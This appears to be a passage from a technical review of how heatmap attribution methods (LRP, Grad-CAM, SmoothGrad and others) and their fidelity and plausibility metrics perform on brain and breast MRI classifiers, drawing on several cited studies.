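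Still, skull-stripping can't explain all the Austrian results. The network trained on whole heads binarised at 27.5% fell from 72.7% to 51.9%, although its scans had not been stripped. One possible cause is that the thresholds pick out different tissue on different scanners. The Austrian patients and controls also came from separate studies, so any difference between the studies is mixed up with the difference between sick and healthy people.

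*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports a similar gain, with skull stripping raising an MRI classifier's accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0%, but attributes it to the removal of irrelevant information. Accuracy alone can't show whether that explanation is right or whether the classifier used traces left by skull stripping.

*An unexpected confounder* (Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika, 2024) partly supports the shortcut reading. They found that networks used brain shape to classify scans from several databases even when shape should not have been clinically relevant. They report that deformable registration, which warps each brain until its contours line up with the others, removed the effect. Tinauer and colleagues, however, had already warped every brain to a standard template. Either their warping left some of the difference in shape, just as they accept that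 it leaves some of the shrinkage, or the trace came from errors in the masks.

### What rests on LRP alone

The LRP maps are the only evidence that the original network, trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans, used the edge of the brain. LRP has highlighted brain regions that contain no signal in tests where researchers placed the signal themselves. It might also produce false highlights at the edge of a stripped brain, because the boundary between tissue and black background is sharp. The study's methods include no deletion test or parameter-randomisation check that could help rule out false highlights.

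When the researchers compared the maps, those from binarised stripped scans had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with the map from ordinary stripped scans, while the whole-head maps had correlations of 0.08 to 0.23 with it. Some of this similarity may arise because all maps of stripped scans are blank outside the brain. Under the basic LRP rule, a black voxel contributes nothing and so receives no relevance. The brightest regions, which held the top 10% of relevance, overlapped little even between stripped versions, with a shared area of 15 to 17% of the combined area.

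A more direct test would be to move the edge of the mask by a voxel or two, without changing the inside of the brain, and check whether the trained network's output changes. Without that test, it seems likely that skull-stripping helped the classifier in a way that did not transfer to other scans, but it is less certain that the bright rim on the LRP maps shows how.

### Shortcuts with and without a location

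Some shortcuts, unlike a mask edge or the hospital marker in the four-region X-ray, have no particular location in the image. Tinauer and colleagues drew their scans from a pool in which one site had contributed 80 control scans and no patient scans, and another had contributed 40 patient scans and no control scans. Matching by age and sex does not correct this imbalance. If each site's scanner produces slightly different contrast, a network could learn to recognise the site, and a perfectly faithful heatmap might then shade the whole brain.

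Demographic shortcuts can be just as diffuse. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) explores them in Alzheimer's classifiers and warns that a model using a feature related to race or sex may perform worse for under-represented groups. Heatmaps are a poor tool for finding such shortcuts, and comparing accuracy across sites and groups is more likely to reveal them.

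Leaving the skull in place is also risky. Tinauer and colleagues grouped the heatmaps from one whole-head network into clusters, and a cluster of Alzheimer's predictions showed relevance in the skull.

### Why an auditor wants the implausible map

If the LRP maps are right and the network relies on the edge of the brain, a clinician would reject the maps, and their overlap with an outline of the hippocampus would be close to zero. But they would be useful to an auditor who checks the model before a hospital uses it, because they give a reason to change the preprocessing and test the model on scans from elsewhere.

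A map that highlighted the hippocampus for the same network would be another map B, and it could lead the auditor to approve a model that fails at a different hospital.

The main argument in defence of fidelity is that a high score for the bright rim would be correct, because the score is about the network. The score becomes misleading when someone reads it as a clinical score and concludes that the rim matters in Alzheimer's disease. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a research hub on causality in healthcare AI, states that an explanation of a model applies to the world only as far as the model has learned something about the world.

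The defence works only if the score measures fidelity correctly, and an odd-looking map can't show whether it does. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites the observation that an unreasonable explanation may come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method. An auditor who sees a bright rim has to find out which is at fault, and the Austrian scans help more with that than a closer look at the map.

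### Is plausibility a legitimate target?

If a faithful map can be implausible for good reason, it is unclear whether researchers should reward plausibility at all. Weina Jin, Xiaoxiao Li and Ghassan Hamarneh (2023) argue against doing so in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, where XAI stands for explainable AI. They cite a review in which 68 of the 181 papers that quantitatively evaluated a new explanation method used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria.

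Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility is a bad target even when heatmaps are reasonably faithful. A network may base its diagnosis on the hippocampus, as a doctor would, and still misdiagnose the patient. The heatmap is then both faithful and plausible, but they call it misleading because it encourages the user to accept the error.

Rewarding plausibility can make this worse. In an invented example, a classifier is right on 80 of 100 scans. Method 1 produces plausible maps for all 100. Method 2 produces plausible maps for 70 of the correct predictions and 4 of the wrong ones. Method 1 scores higher on plausibility, 100% to 74%, but its maps don't help a doctor find the 20 errors. With method 2, a doctor who rechecks the 26 scans with implausible maps will see 16 of the errors again. Jin and colleagues argue that a doctor and a model can do better together than either alone only if the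 doctor trusts the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

They also answer the usual reasons for wanting plausible maps:

- Plausible maps are easier to understand, but there are other ways to make an explanation understandable, such as a more expressive form than a heatmap.
- An expert's outline can test whether a model finds a lesion but, as Jacovi and Goldberg also argued, not whether an explanation reflects the model.
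- A model that has learned better features may produce more plausible maps, but that is a reason to improve the model. Choosing a different attribution method leaves the model as it was.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports the objection, similar to the last of these reasons, that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" only tests the model's accuracy. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) is milder and asks researchers not to use plausibility as their only measure.

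The reply is that a clinician diagnosing a patient needs to see regions that bear on that patient, not to audit software. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) keeps plausibility as a criterion, on the view that a heatmap for pneumonia should highlight the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of it. Dembinsky and colleagues also keep it, because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), Jin, Li and Hamarneh had themselves described how clinical users judge an explanation's plausibility to verify the model's decision and spot possible errors.

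That use depends on some maps being implausible. If developers choose the attribution method that most often pleases doctors, they weaken the signal that doctors are supposed to check. In the later paper, Jin and colleagues allow for this use. They accept plausibility as an intermediate step if researchers test whether it tracks something useful, such as correct decisions or bias.

The bedside reply is right about what the clinician needs, but a more plausible heatmap of the same model can't provide it. If the network classifies a patient by the edge of the brain mask, a doctor can't learn how it reached its answer from a bright hippocampus. The model itself has to change. *Increasing Feature Sparsity in Alzheimer's Disease Classification with Relevance-Guided Deep Learning* describes one way to change it, by guiding the network during training so that its relevance falls on brain tissue.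 The abstract reports more physiologically plausible results and less influence from skull stripping. But because this training rewards maps that stay inside the brain, such maps are weaker evidence that the network has stopped using the mask edge. The network still needs testing on scans from other hospitals.

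## Brain scans with a known signal: which maps find it

The skull-stripping study could not fully establish whether its network used the edge of the brain or LRP highlighted it by mistake, because nobody knew in advance which regions the network should need. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, designed prediction tasks where the location of the signal was known. They trained 3D versions of ResNet-50 on MRI scans of about 45,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

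Earlier researchers inserted artificial lesions into scans. Siegel and colleagues object that a network may then learn to detect the insertion, and we would learn little about real anatomy from that. They left the scans unaltered and changed what the network had to predict.

### Four kinds of prediction task

In the first stage, each network predicted one measure of one brain structure, such as the volume of the left caudate, deep in the brain. Raw measures would not work as targets because brain regions vary together. A network could estimate hippocampal volume from the ventricles, and a map that highlighted the ventricles would then be faithful.

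To remove this shared variation, the researchers used principal component analysis to reduce a large set of other brain measures, none describing the target structure, to a smaller number of common patterns, such as overall brain size. They then subtracted whatever these patterns could predict about the target. The remainder, called a corrected measure, describes how far the caudate differs from what the rest of the brain would suggest. They made ten corrected measures, removing between 15 and 425 patterns for each. They chose the number by eye, from images of where voxel brightness correlated with the remainder.

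The second stage combined corrected measures into two "artificial diseases". A person had the first if a fold called the gyrus rectus had a large surface area and the caudate had a small volume. The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly, but about 75% of the people were controls, so a network that always answered "control" would have scored almost as well. A map that misses one of the two regions may therefore be faithful to a network that learned only part of the pattern.

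In the third stage, a network predicted the total volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright spots on MRI that doctors associate with stroke and dementia. Software outlined each person's lesions to provide the reference. The researchers did not correct this target for shared variation, so the network could have used other signs of ageing. But it predicted 93% of the variance in lesion volume, which would be hard to do without using the lesions.

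The fourth stage used brain age, a network's estimate of a person's age from the scan. Because nobody knows where this signal lies, Siegel and colleagues compared the 17 regions each map highlighted most with 17 regions that change with age according to earlier research. They acknowledge that this comparison tests plausibility.

### Removing the target region

The researchers checked the ten corrected measures by blacking out the target structure in every scan and training new networks on the altered scans. R², the share of variance the networks could predict, fell to 0.00 for seven of the ten measures, including the brightness of the pallidum, another deep structure, where it had been 0.74. For the volume of the caudate, it fell from 0.88 to 0.03. The exception was the brain stem, where R² fell only from 0.77 to 0.31. The networks could still partly predict that measure from the rest of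 the scan, so a highlight outside the brain stem is not necessarily a mistake.

Retraining can show whether the rest of the scan predicts the target on its own, though it is a poor way to find out what a particular network used. For nine measures, the rest of the scan has almost no predictive power. How precisely this locates the signal is less clear, because the paper gives the margin blacked out around each structure as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If 20 mm is right, the signal could lie in neighbouring tissue.

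### SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LRP

Siegel and colleagues scored the maps in three ways. They measured relevance mass accuracy against the target region, adding a 2 mm margin for the corrected measures. The true-positive rate was the percentage of scans in which the target was among the three most highlighted regions. The false-positive rate was the percentage of scans in which a spot more than 2 cm from the target was brighter than nearly everything in and around the target.

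Across tasks, SmoothGrad had significantly higher relevance mass accuracy than every version of Grad-CAM and LRP. The paper's charts rescale each task's scores so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which shows the order of the methods but not the size of the gaps between them. The other two scores show how large the differences could be. The table gives all values as percentages. Its Grad-CAM results use the last convolutional layer, and its LRP column gives the range for four sets of rules.

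| Corrected measure | Grad-CAM, true positives | SmoothGrad, true positives | LRP, false positives | SmoothGrad, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71 | 99 | 11–45 | 1 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0 | 99 | 26–48 | 1 |
| Caudate, volume | 84 | 100 | 29–59 | 0 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6 | 99 | 41–72 | 0 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0 | 99 | 86–99 | 4 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14 | 100 | 63–86 | 22 |
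| Orbital gyrus, area | 68 | 99 | 23–35 | 5 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61 | 99 | 8–22 | 2 |

Grad-CAM was inconsistent, usually finding the caudate but never the nearby putamen. Taking the feature maps from an earlier layer raised its success on the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered it on the caudate from 84% to 8%. Someone who did not already know where the signal was would have no way to choose the layer.

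LRP produced false highlights, often on both sides of the brain, which a reader could easily mistake for a disease that affects several regions. The basic idea of LRP may still be sound, because its simplest rule, which multiplies the gradient by the voxel's value, did well. The rules that failed were ones researchers had refined on photographs. Siegel and colleagues suggest that these rules may pull relevance towards high-contrast boundaries, mishandle evidence that lowers the output, or exaggerate extreme voxel values, but did not test these explanations separately. Two of the four rule sets pass back only positive contributions through most of the network, much like the version of LRP that put a bright rim around the brain in the Alzheimer's study, so that rim could be the same kind of artefact.

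A repeat with a different network, DenseNet-121, gave the same overall pattern.

### Opposite maps of the same network

The choice of heatmap method can reverse a medical conclusion. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to predict age from MRI and compared its heatmaps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis (MS) with those for similar people without it. MS can enlarge the ventricles, as ageing does. In the maps from LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, the area around the ventricles contributed more to the predicted age in patients than in controls, which suggests that the network treated the effects of MS as ageing. In the maps from SmoothGrad and two other methods, the same area contributed less in patients, as if the network had learned to discount the disease. The methods disagreed in the same way on a second network trained from different starting values.

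Siegel and colleagues argue that the two accounts can't both be true. They might be, though, because the methods define importance differently. The gradient can be small where very large ventricles have already had their full effect on the predicted age. But DeepLift, one of the methods that agreed with SmoothGrad, should be less affected by this because it compares the scan with a baseline. The corrected measures give some reason to trust SmoothGrad more here, though they involve different networks and a different question.

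### Why photographs are a poor guide

The researchers also ran the attribution methods on ImageNet photographs, using a two-dimensional ResNet-50 and outlines of the main object in 7,769 images. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM scoring high on relevance mass accuracy and SmoothGrad doing comparatively badly.

Siegel and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between photographs and brain scans. A dog in a photograph is large, has clear edges and consists of parts such as ears and paws. Late layers combine these parts into something like "dog", so Grad-CAM can locate the dog from the last layer even on a coarse grid. A white matter lesion is a small group of unusually bright voxels with no parts to combine. The information that locates it may be in early layers, and a coarse grid can blur out the lesion. Likewise, LRP rules that trace sharp outlines work well for a dog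 but can highlight the border of a ventricle when the signal is in the faint contrast of the putamen.

This explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differ in what counts as correct. For the corrected measures, the researchers had checked that the rest of the brain could not predict the target. For the photographs, they assumed that the network relied on the object. That assumption can be wrong, as with Petsiuk and colleagues' car on a road, so SmoothGrad could have scored lower partly because it highlighted backgrounds that the network did use. The researchers also discarded negative values for photographs but counted them for brain scans. The reversal is good evidence that a ranking from photographs may not hold for MRI, but it doesn't show which difference caused it.

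### What the study implies for the metrics

Siegel and colleagues scored maps only by comparing them with anatomy. They did not measure fidelity or complexity in the sense used here, whether by deletion or insertion tests, infidelity, entropy or a Gini index. The study therefore tests attribution methods and bears on the metrics only indirectly. On its networks, a sound fidelity metric should presumably give SmoothGrad a better score than LRP, but the study didn't check whether any metric does. A later validation on UK Biobank scans tests metrics directly.

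The history of LRP gives a reason to distrust complexity scores. According to Siegel and colleagues, researchers came to prefer the newer rules partly because they produce sparser maps with clearer outlines than the simplest rule. The newer rules' maps also locate objects well in photographs. On brain scans, however, the simplest rule did well and the newer ones produced false highlights. Choosing between the rules by sparsity might well have led to the worse maps, although nobody measured the sparsity of the brain maps.

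Before scoring, the researchers kept only about the top 1% of values in each brain map, because this gave the best results for nearly all methods. A count of nonzero voxels would then be about the same for every method, so this step would have hidden some of the difference in any case.

### A region that helps without showing the disease

Even a correct map can highlight a region that has no link to the disease. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain how this happens with two features:

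x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Suppose a disease enlarges one brain structure, and z is 1 in patients and −1 in healthy people. The measured size of the structure, x₁, also depends on head size, η. A measurement of a second region, x₂, depends only on head size. x₂ alone can't distinguish patients from healthy people, but a model can recover z exactly by calculating x₁ − x₂, because head size cancels out. A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable.

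For a patient with η = 2, x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2 and the output is 1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 2. A map with values of 3 and −2 predicts both changes, so its infidelity is 0 when the tester removes one region at a time. A map with values of 3 on the diseased structure and 0 on the other region has an infidelity of 2. The second map still scores higher on relevance mass accuracy, because all of its importance is on the diseased structure, compared with 60% for the first map.

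Wilming and colleagues show mathematically that a version of the deletion test also gives importance to the suppressor, x₂. This is correct as a measure of fidelity, because the model does use that region. But they propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and x₂ is not. Under this requirement, which *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also argues for, a map can be faithful to the model and still be wrong about the disease.

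The problem affects several common methods. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that gradient-based importance scores and LRP reduce to the model's weights for linear models like this one. The suppressor's weight here is as large as that of the diseased structure. Wilming and colleagues describe an alternative that calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output. This method gives the suppressor a score of zero, but it would do badly on a fidelity test.

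Suppressors weaken one of Siegel and colleagues' conclusions. A corrected measure is a structure's size minus what the rest of the brain predicts, so the network needs some information about the rest of the brain, just as the model above needs x₂. Removing the target region can't rule out that the network uses this information. Without x₁, x₂ predicts nothing, so R² falls to zero even though the original model used both.

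In their main text, Siegel and colleagues treat any highlight outside the target as an error of the attribution method. In the supplement, they accept that some highlights might reflect suppressors, but argue that biomedical maps should prioritise regions directly related to the target. That is reasonable for a clinical map, but some of LRP's "false" highlights might still be faithful to the network. SmoothGrad's low false-positive rate suggests that no distant spot strongly influenced the output, though keeping only the top 1% of values would hide weak influences spread over the whole brain. Altering the regions that LRP highlighted and checking whether the trained network's output changed would help show whether those highlights are faithful.

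### Watermarks that attract importance

A map may also highlight something simply because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a pale, translucent watermark to some of the photographs and trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

- In the first version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, which made it a shortcut.
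- In the second, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the animal.
- In the third, none had it.

The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs.

Clark and colleagues then used five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, to compare the average importance of the watermark's pixels with the average for the whole image. For Integrated Gradients on watermarked cats, the ratio was 1.89 when the watermark was a shortcut in training, 1.72 when it was uninformative and 2.44 when the training images had no watermark. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network, gave 1.79. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether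 the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative during training explained only 2 to 3%.

A bright watermark on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. A heatmap can also fail to show a shortcut that the network has learned. For such a network, a missing watermark is evidence for "cat", but when Clark and colleagues removed the watermark, the importance of that area fell almost to the average for the image.

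A further experiment inverted the colour encoding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients) and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients reversed in the same way for networks that had seen watermarks in training. This is probably partly because some of these methods multiply by the pixel's value.

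The second study changed the lightness of whole images instead of using a watermark. In its 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, many animals were darker and many vehicles lighter, so networks could use lightness as a shortcut. The AUROC of networks trained on these photographs fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped predicting the class. Four of the five methods assigned lightness more importance in brighter images and less in darker ones, whether or not it had been a shortcut.

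Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mainly on the test image rather than the model, but the experiments don't quite establish this. The networks that had never seen a watermark became less accurate when it appeared, and their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the test set where it was more common on dogs. The watermark must have changed some of their outputs, so a faithful map could highlight it. An uninformative watermark could also be a suppressor, if the network used its visible parts to correct for the pixels it covered. Clark and colleagues note that trying to "fix" such a network could make it worse. They did not measure the fidelity of individual maps, which would have helped distinguish these cases from errors in the maps. They also tested only one type of network for each task and did not test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

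Clark and colleagues warn that lesions often stand out on MRI, so a method that favours conspicuous features could find them whatever the network had learned. SmoothGrad's success with white matter lesions in the brain benchmark may therefore not show that its maps reflect what the network learned. Its success with the putamen and pallidum is harder to explain this way, because it found them in 99% of scans even though they have little contrast with their surroundings.

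## Breast MRI: fidelity rankings that change with the test

A deletion test has to replace the pixels it removes with something. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares four replacements using the same breast MRI classifier and the same heatmaps. Painting the removed patches black gave Grad-CAM a score of 0.347 and a random order 0.355, where lower is better. Hiding the patches from the network without painting over them gave scores of 0.336 and 0.512, respectively. Grad-CAM's maps therefore look no better than chance when patches are painted black, but much better than chance when they are hidden.

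### A weak classifier and seven attribution methods

The September 2026 study used 1,022 public scans from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge 2025. Each scan showed one breast and was labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Poolpol and colleagues trained the classifier on 792 scans, validated it on 114 and tested it on 116, with no patient in more than one set.

The classifier is a vision transformer, which cuts each slice of the scan into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, each token is updated with information from the others, weighted by attention weights. A second transformer then combines the slices into one prediction. The classifier got 57% of the test scans right. It did best on malignant lesions, with an AUROC of 0.81, but still missed 47% of them.

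Two of the seven attribution methods use only attention weights. Last-layer Attention shows the final layer's weights, while Attention Rollout combines the weights of all layers to estimate how information flows from each patch to the output. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR use both attention weights and the gradient of a class score. The remaining two methods are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies features and gradients position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

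### Four ways to remove a patch

Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded the model's confidence after each step. Before the scans enter the network, software converts their brightness to standard deviations above or below the average. Black masking set removed patches to −10 and white masking set them to 10, values darker and brighter than any voxel in the test scans. Minimum-intensity replacement used the darkest value in the scan. Attention masking left the brightness unchanged but stopped the other tokens from using any information from the removed patch.

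The table shows the deletion areas for the methods that explain one class at a time.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
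| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

With black masking, all the scores lie within 0.012 of each other and HiResCAM does slightly worse than chance. One would expect this if the black patches affected the network so strongly that it gave the same three probabilities to every scan containing them. The probabilities add up to 1 and the study averages its scores over the three classes, so the average confidence would be one third whatever the order of removal. The scores for black masking are all just above one third.

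Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the heatmap methods perform similarly to random masking when masked areas are replaced with a fixed intensity. Their results support this for black but not for white. With white masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.332 and the random order scored 0.409, with 95% confidence intervals that are well apart. Black and white were the same number of standard deviations from the average brightness, so distance from the average can't be the only factor.

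### Why a black square is not neutral

A scan full of black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the squares themselves as well as to the missing evidence, as Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiment suggested. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls the reaction to the squares "missingness bias".

In one study, researchers blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the altered images to a ResNet-50. As more patches disappeared, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely irrelevant to the photograph. The predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which should have made little difference. A vision transformer that skipped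 the removed patches, as in attention masking, usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class.

Missingness bias can make a random order score well because of the damage it does to the image. A random order scatters black squares over the whole image, while a heatmap's order tends to remove neighbouring patches together. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that scattered removal may disrupt a model's output more because it adds a pattern of its own. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* also reports that the fall in output comes partly from isolated pixels and partly from the information lost with the removed pixels.

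Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Jain and colleagues retrained the networks on images with half of the patches missing. This reduced the bias in the ResNet but, as with remove-and-retrain, it means testing a different network.
- *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) fills removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, plus a little noise. Rankings then agreed better between tests with and without retraining, and between tests that removed the most important pixels first and tests that removed the least important first. Filling the gaps with a generative model was less stable, because it introduced artefacts of its own when 90% of the image was missing.
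- *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacement. Averaging makes a result depend less on any one choice, but a replacement that can't distinguish a heatmap from chance still adds noise to the average.

Attention masking is probably the best of the four options for the breast MRI classifier, and Poolpol and colleagues used it for the rest of their study, partly because it separated the methods more. However, a wider gap between heatmaps and the random order doesn't prove that the test is more accurate. When a random order removes half of the patches, some patches that show the lesion probably remain, and the network may still recognise it from those. A map with one compact bright area removes all the patches there at once. Part of the gap between 0.336 and 0.512 could therefore come from compactness, even if the bright area is only roughly in the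 right place.

A fairer comparison would use equally compact maps that were not made from the network being tested. Jain and colleagues did this with LIME, an attribution method that switches off image regions in many combinations to estimate how much each one matters. They compared a network's own LIME maps with maps from another training run of the same design, maps from the other type of network, and random maps. On the ResNet, when patches were blacked out, all four kinds of map changed the prediction at about the same rate. On the transformer, when patches were skipped, the network's own maps did best and those from the other training run came second. This is good evidence that skipping patches can reveal real differences in fidelity, at least for photographs. The breast MRI study included no such comparison.

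### How much the ranking changed

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places with every replacement strategy. Their order varied, but they were never more than 0.010 apart and their confidence intervals always overlapped. They were also the strongest class-specific methods in an earlier study of medical images by Barekatain and Glocker. Poolpol and colleagues therefore overstate how the top methods behave when they conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement strategy. The strategy had its largest effect on the distance between the methods and the random order.

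The lower ranks are harder to judge because the paper gives two deletion scores for GMAR with attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445. The 0.412 score has the same confidence interval as Grad-SAM, which suggests a copying error. If 0.445 is correct, GMAR drops below HiResCAM, which ranked last among the real methods with the other three replacements.

The researchers also calculated the area over only the first 30% of removals, because readers mostly look at a heatmap's brightest part. Gradient Attention Rollout did best on this early deletion score, with 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117. Grad-CAM did best on insertion, with 0.637 to 0.621. The intervals all overlap, so with 116 scans neither method is clearly better.

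Grad-SAM's results differed more between tests. It clearly beat the random order on deletion, where lower is better (0.412 to 0.512), but its insertion score of 0.525 was well within the margin of error of the random order's 0.505. Someone who ran only the insertion test could reasonably doubt that Grad-SAM's maps give any information about the model.

### Maps for one class and maps for all

Grad-CAM explains a particular class, such as "malignant", while Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout produce the same map for every class. This gives Grad-CAM an advantage in a deletion test, which tracks the model's confidence in a single class. Suppose one patch raises the probability of malignancy and another lowers it. Both affect the model's output, and a map shared by all classes may highlight both. But removing the second patch raises the confidence in malignancy, so highlighting it worsens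 the map's deletion score.

To compare the two kinds of method more fairly, Poolpol and colleagues made the gradient-based maps class-agnostic by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to that of the random order. Gradient Attention Rollout's rose from 0.336 to 0.409, close to Last-layer Attention at 0.407 and Attention Rollout at 0.413. The scores of Grad-SAM, GMAR and HiResCAM hardly changed.

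Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the class-specific methods' advantage comes from information about the class rather than from a better way of calculating importance. That is likely, but they also used absolute gradients for the averaged maps, so evidence for and against a class counted alike, whereas the original maps kept only positive values. Either the averaging or the switch to absolute gradients could have made Grad-CAM's maps worse. The researchers don't claim that their averaging is optimal.

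Some heatmaps show why the model classified a scan as malignant, and others show which parts of the scan affected the output at all. The first kind is usually the relevant one for a doctor. A paper that ranks both kinds together compares answers to different questions.

### Same lesion, different scores

In the malignant scan shown in the paper, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, so a radiologist might be satisfied with any of the maps. Yet across the test set, HiResCAM's deletion score was 0.417 and Grad-CAM's was 0.336, and their intervals did not overlap. Grad-CAM's map of the malignant scan was also the most diffuse. A complexity score would have penalized that, although Grad-CAM had the best or joint best result on both full tests. In the scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps despite their similar average scores.

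The comparison is loose because it is between a few pictures and averages over 116 scans from three classes. Poolpol and colleagues did not measure how much of each map fell on the lesion, so the study can't show whether maps with better fidelity scores also located the lesion better. It does show that maps can agree on the lesion and still differ greatly in how the rest of each map relates to the model.

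The weak classifier is only a limited problem because, as Poolpol and colleagues point out, even a bad model can have faithful maps. But when a model is often unsure, its confidence has less room to fall in the deletion test, and a stronger model might use different evidence. The study also covers only one task and one architecture. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets and found that the methods' rankings varied significantly between a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. In dermatology, *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* reports that conclusions about whether maps are equally faithful for different groups are highly sensitive to the architecture and the fidelity metric.

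### Scoring explanations that should be perfect

The breast MRI study can show that fidelity tests disagree, but not which of them is right, because nobody knows the true fidelity of the maps. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover tried to get around this in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (January 2024) by scoring explanations of an interpretable model.

The researchers used a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question was whether one pixel was brighter than some value, and the answer determined the next question. For each image, the tree used only the pixels on its path through these questions. The researchers marked those pixels as important and weighted them by impurity, a measure of how well a question had sorted the training images. Because they read this explanation directly from the tree, they considered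 its fidelity perfect and expected a sound metric to give it a perfect score.

They trained one tree on 50,000 images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Each image's label was a number calculated from its count of each shape. They then scored the explanations for 2,000 further images from each set. Besides faithfulness correlation and infidelity, they tested region perturbation and faithfulness estimate. Region perturbation is the version of deletion that measures the area over the curve. Faithfulness estimate correlates importance with the drop in output from removing one region at a time.

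| Score | Expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say in their abstract that the best score was 30% away from the expected value, but that score, 0.79, is only 21% away from 1. They also describe all four metrics as significantly worse on textured backgrounds, although region perturbation scored slightly higher on them. They attribute the general decline to unfamiliar images, since blacking out part of a texture creates something that was not in the training data, while blacking out part of a black background changes little. They conclude that current fidelity metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

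They also raise a problem that applies to medicine in particular. Many classifiers have a default class, such as "normal", for anything that doesn't match the others. Removing regions from a normal scan may leave the prediction at "normal", so a deletion test has no change to measure. The no-lesion class in the breast MRI study could have this problem.

### Can a correct explanation get a perfect score?

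The conclusion of the decision-tree study depends on the assumption that a sound metric gives a correct explanation a perfect score, which is impossible for some models. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if pixels A and B are both bright and 0 otherwise. An image in which both are bright also contains pixels C and D, which the tree never checks. The correct explanation is that A and B matter equally and C and D don't matter.

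A tester who darkens two pixels at a time can choose from six pairs. Darkening any pair except C and D lowers the output from 1 to 0. A map that gives A and B a weight of 1 each predicts the drop by adding weights, so it predicts 2 for the pair A and B and 1 for each pair that contains only one of them. Its faithfulness correlation is 0.77, and no other set of weights does better. (The 0.79 in the table is unrelated.) The correlation is below 1 because a heatmap can't express "both are necessary", which is a real limitation of heatmaps and not an error in the metric.

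The impurity weights cause a separate problem because they describe how useful a question was across the training images, while the metrics measure how one output changes when a pixel changes. If a pixel on the path is already black and the tester replaces it with black, the output doesn't change, however high the pixel's impurity weight. The explanation identifies the right pixels, but there is no reason to expect its weights to match the drops in output.

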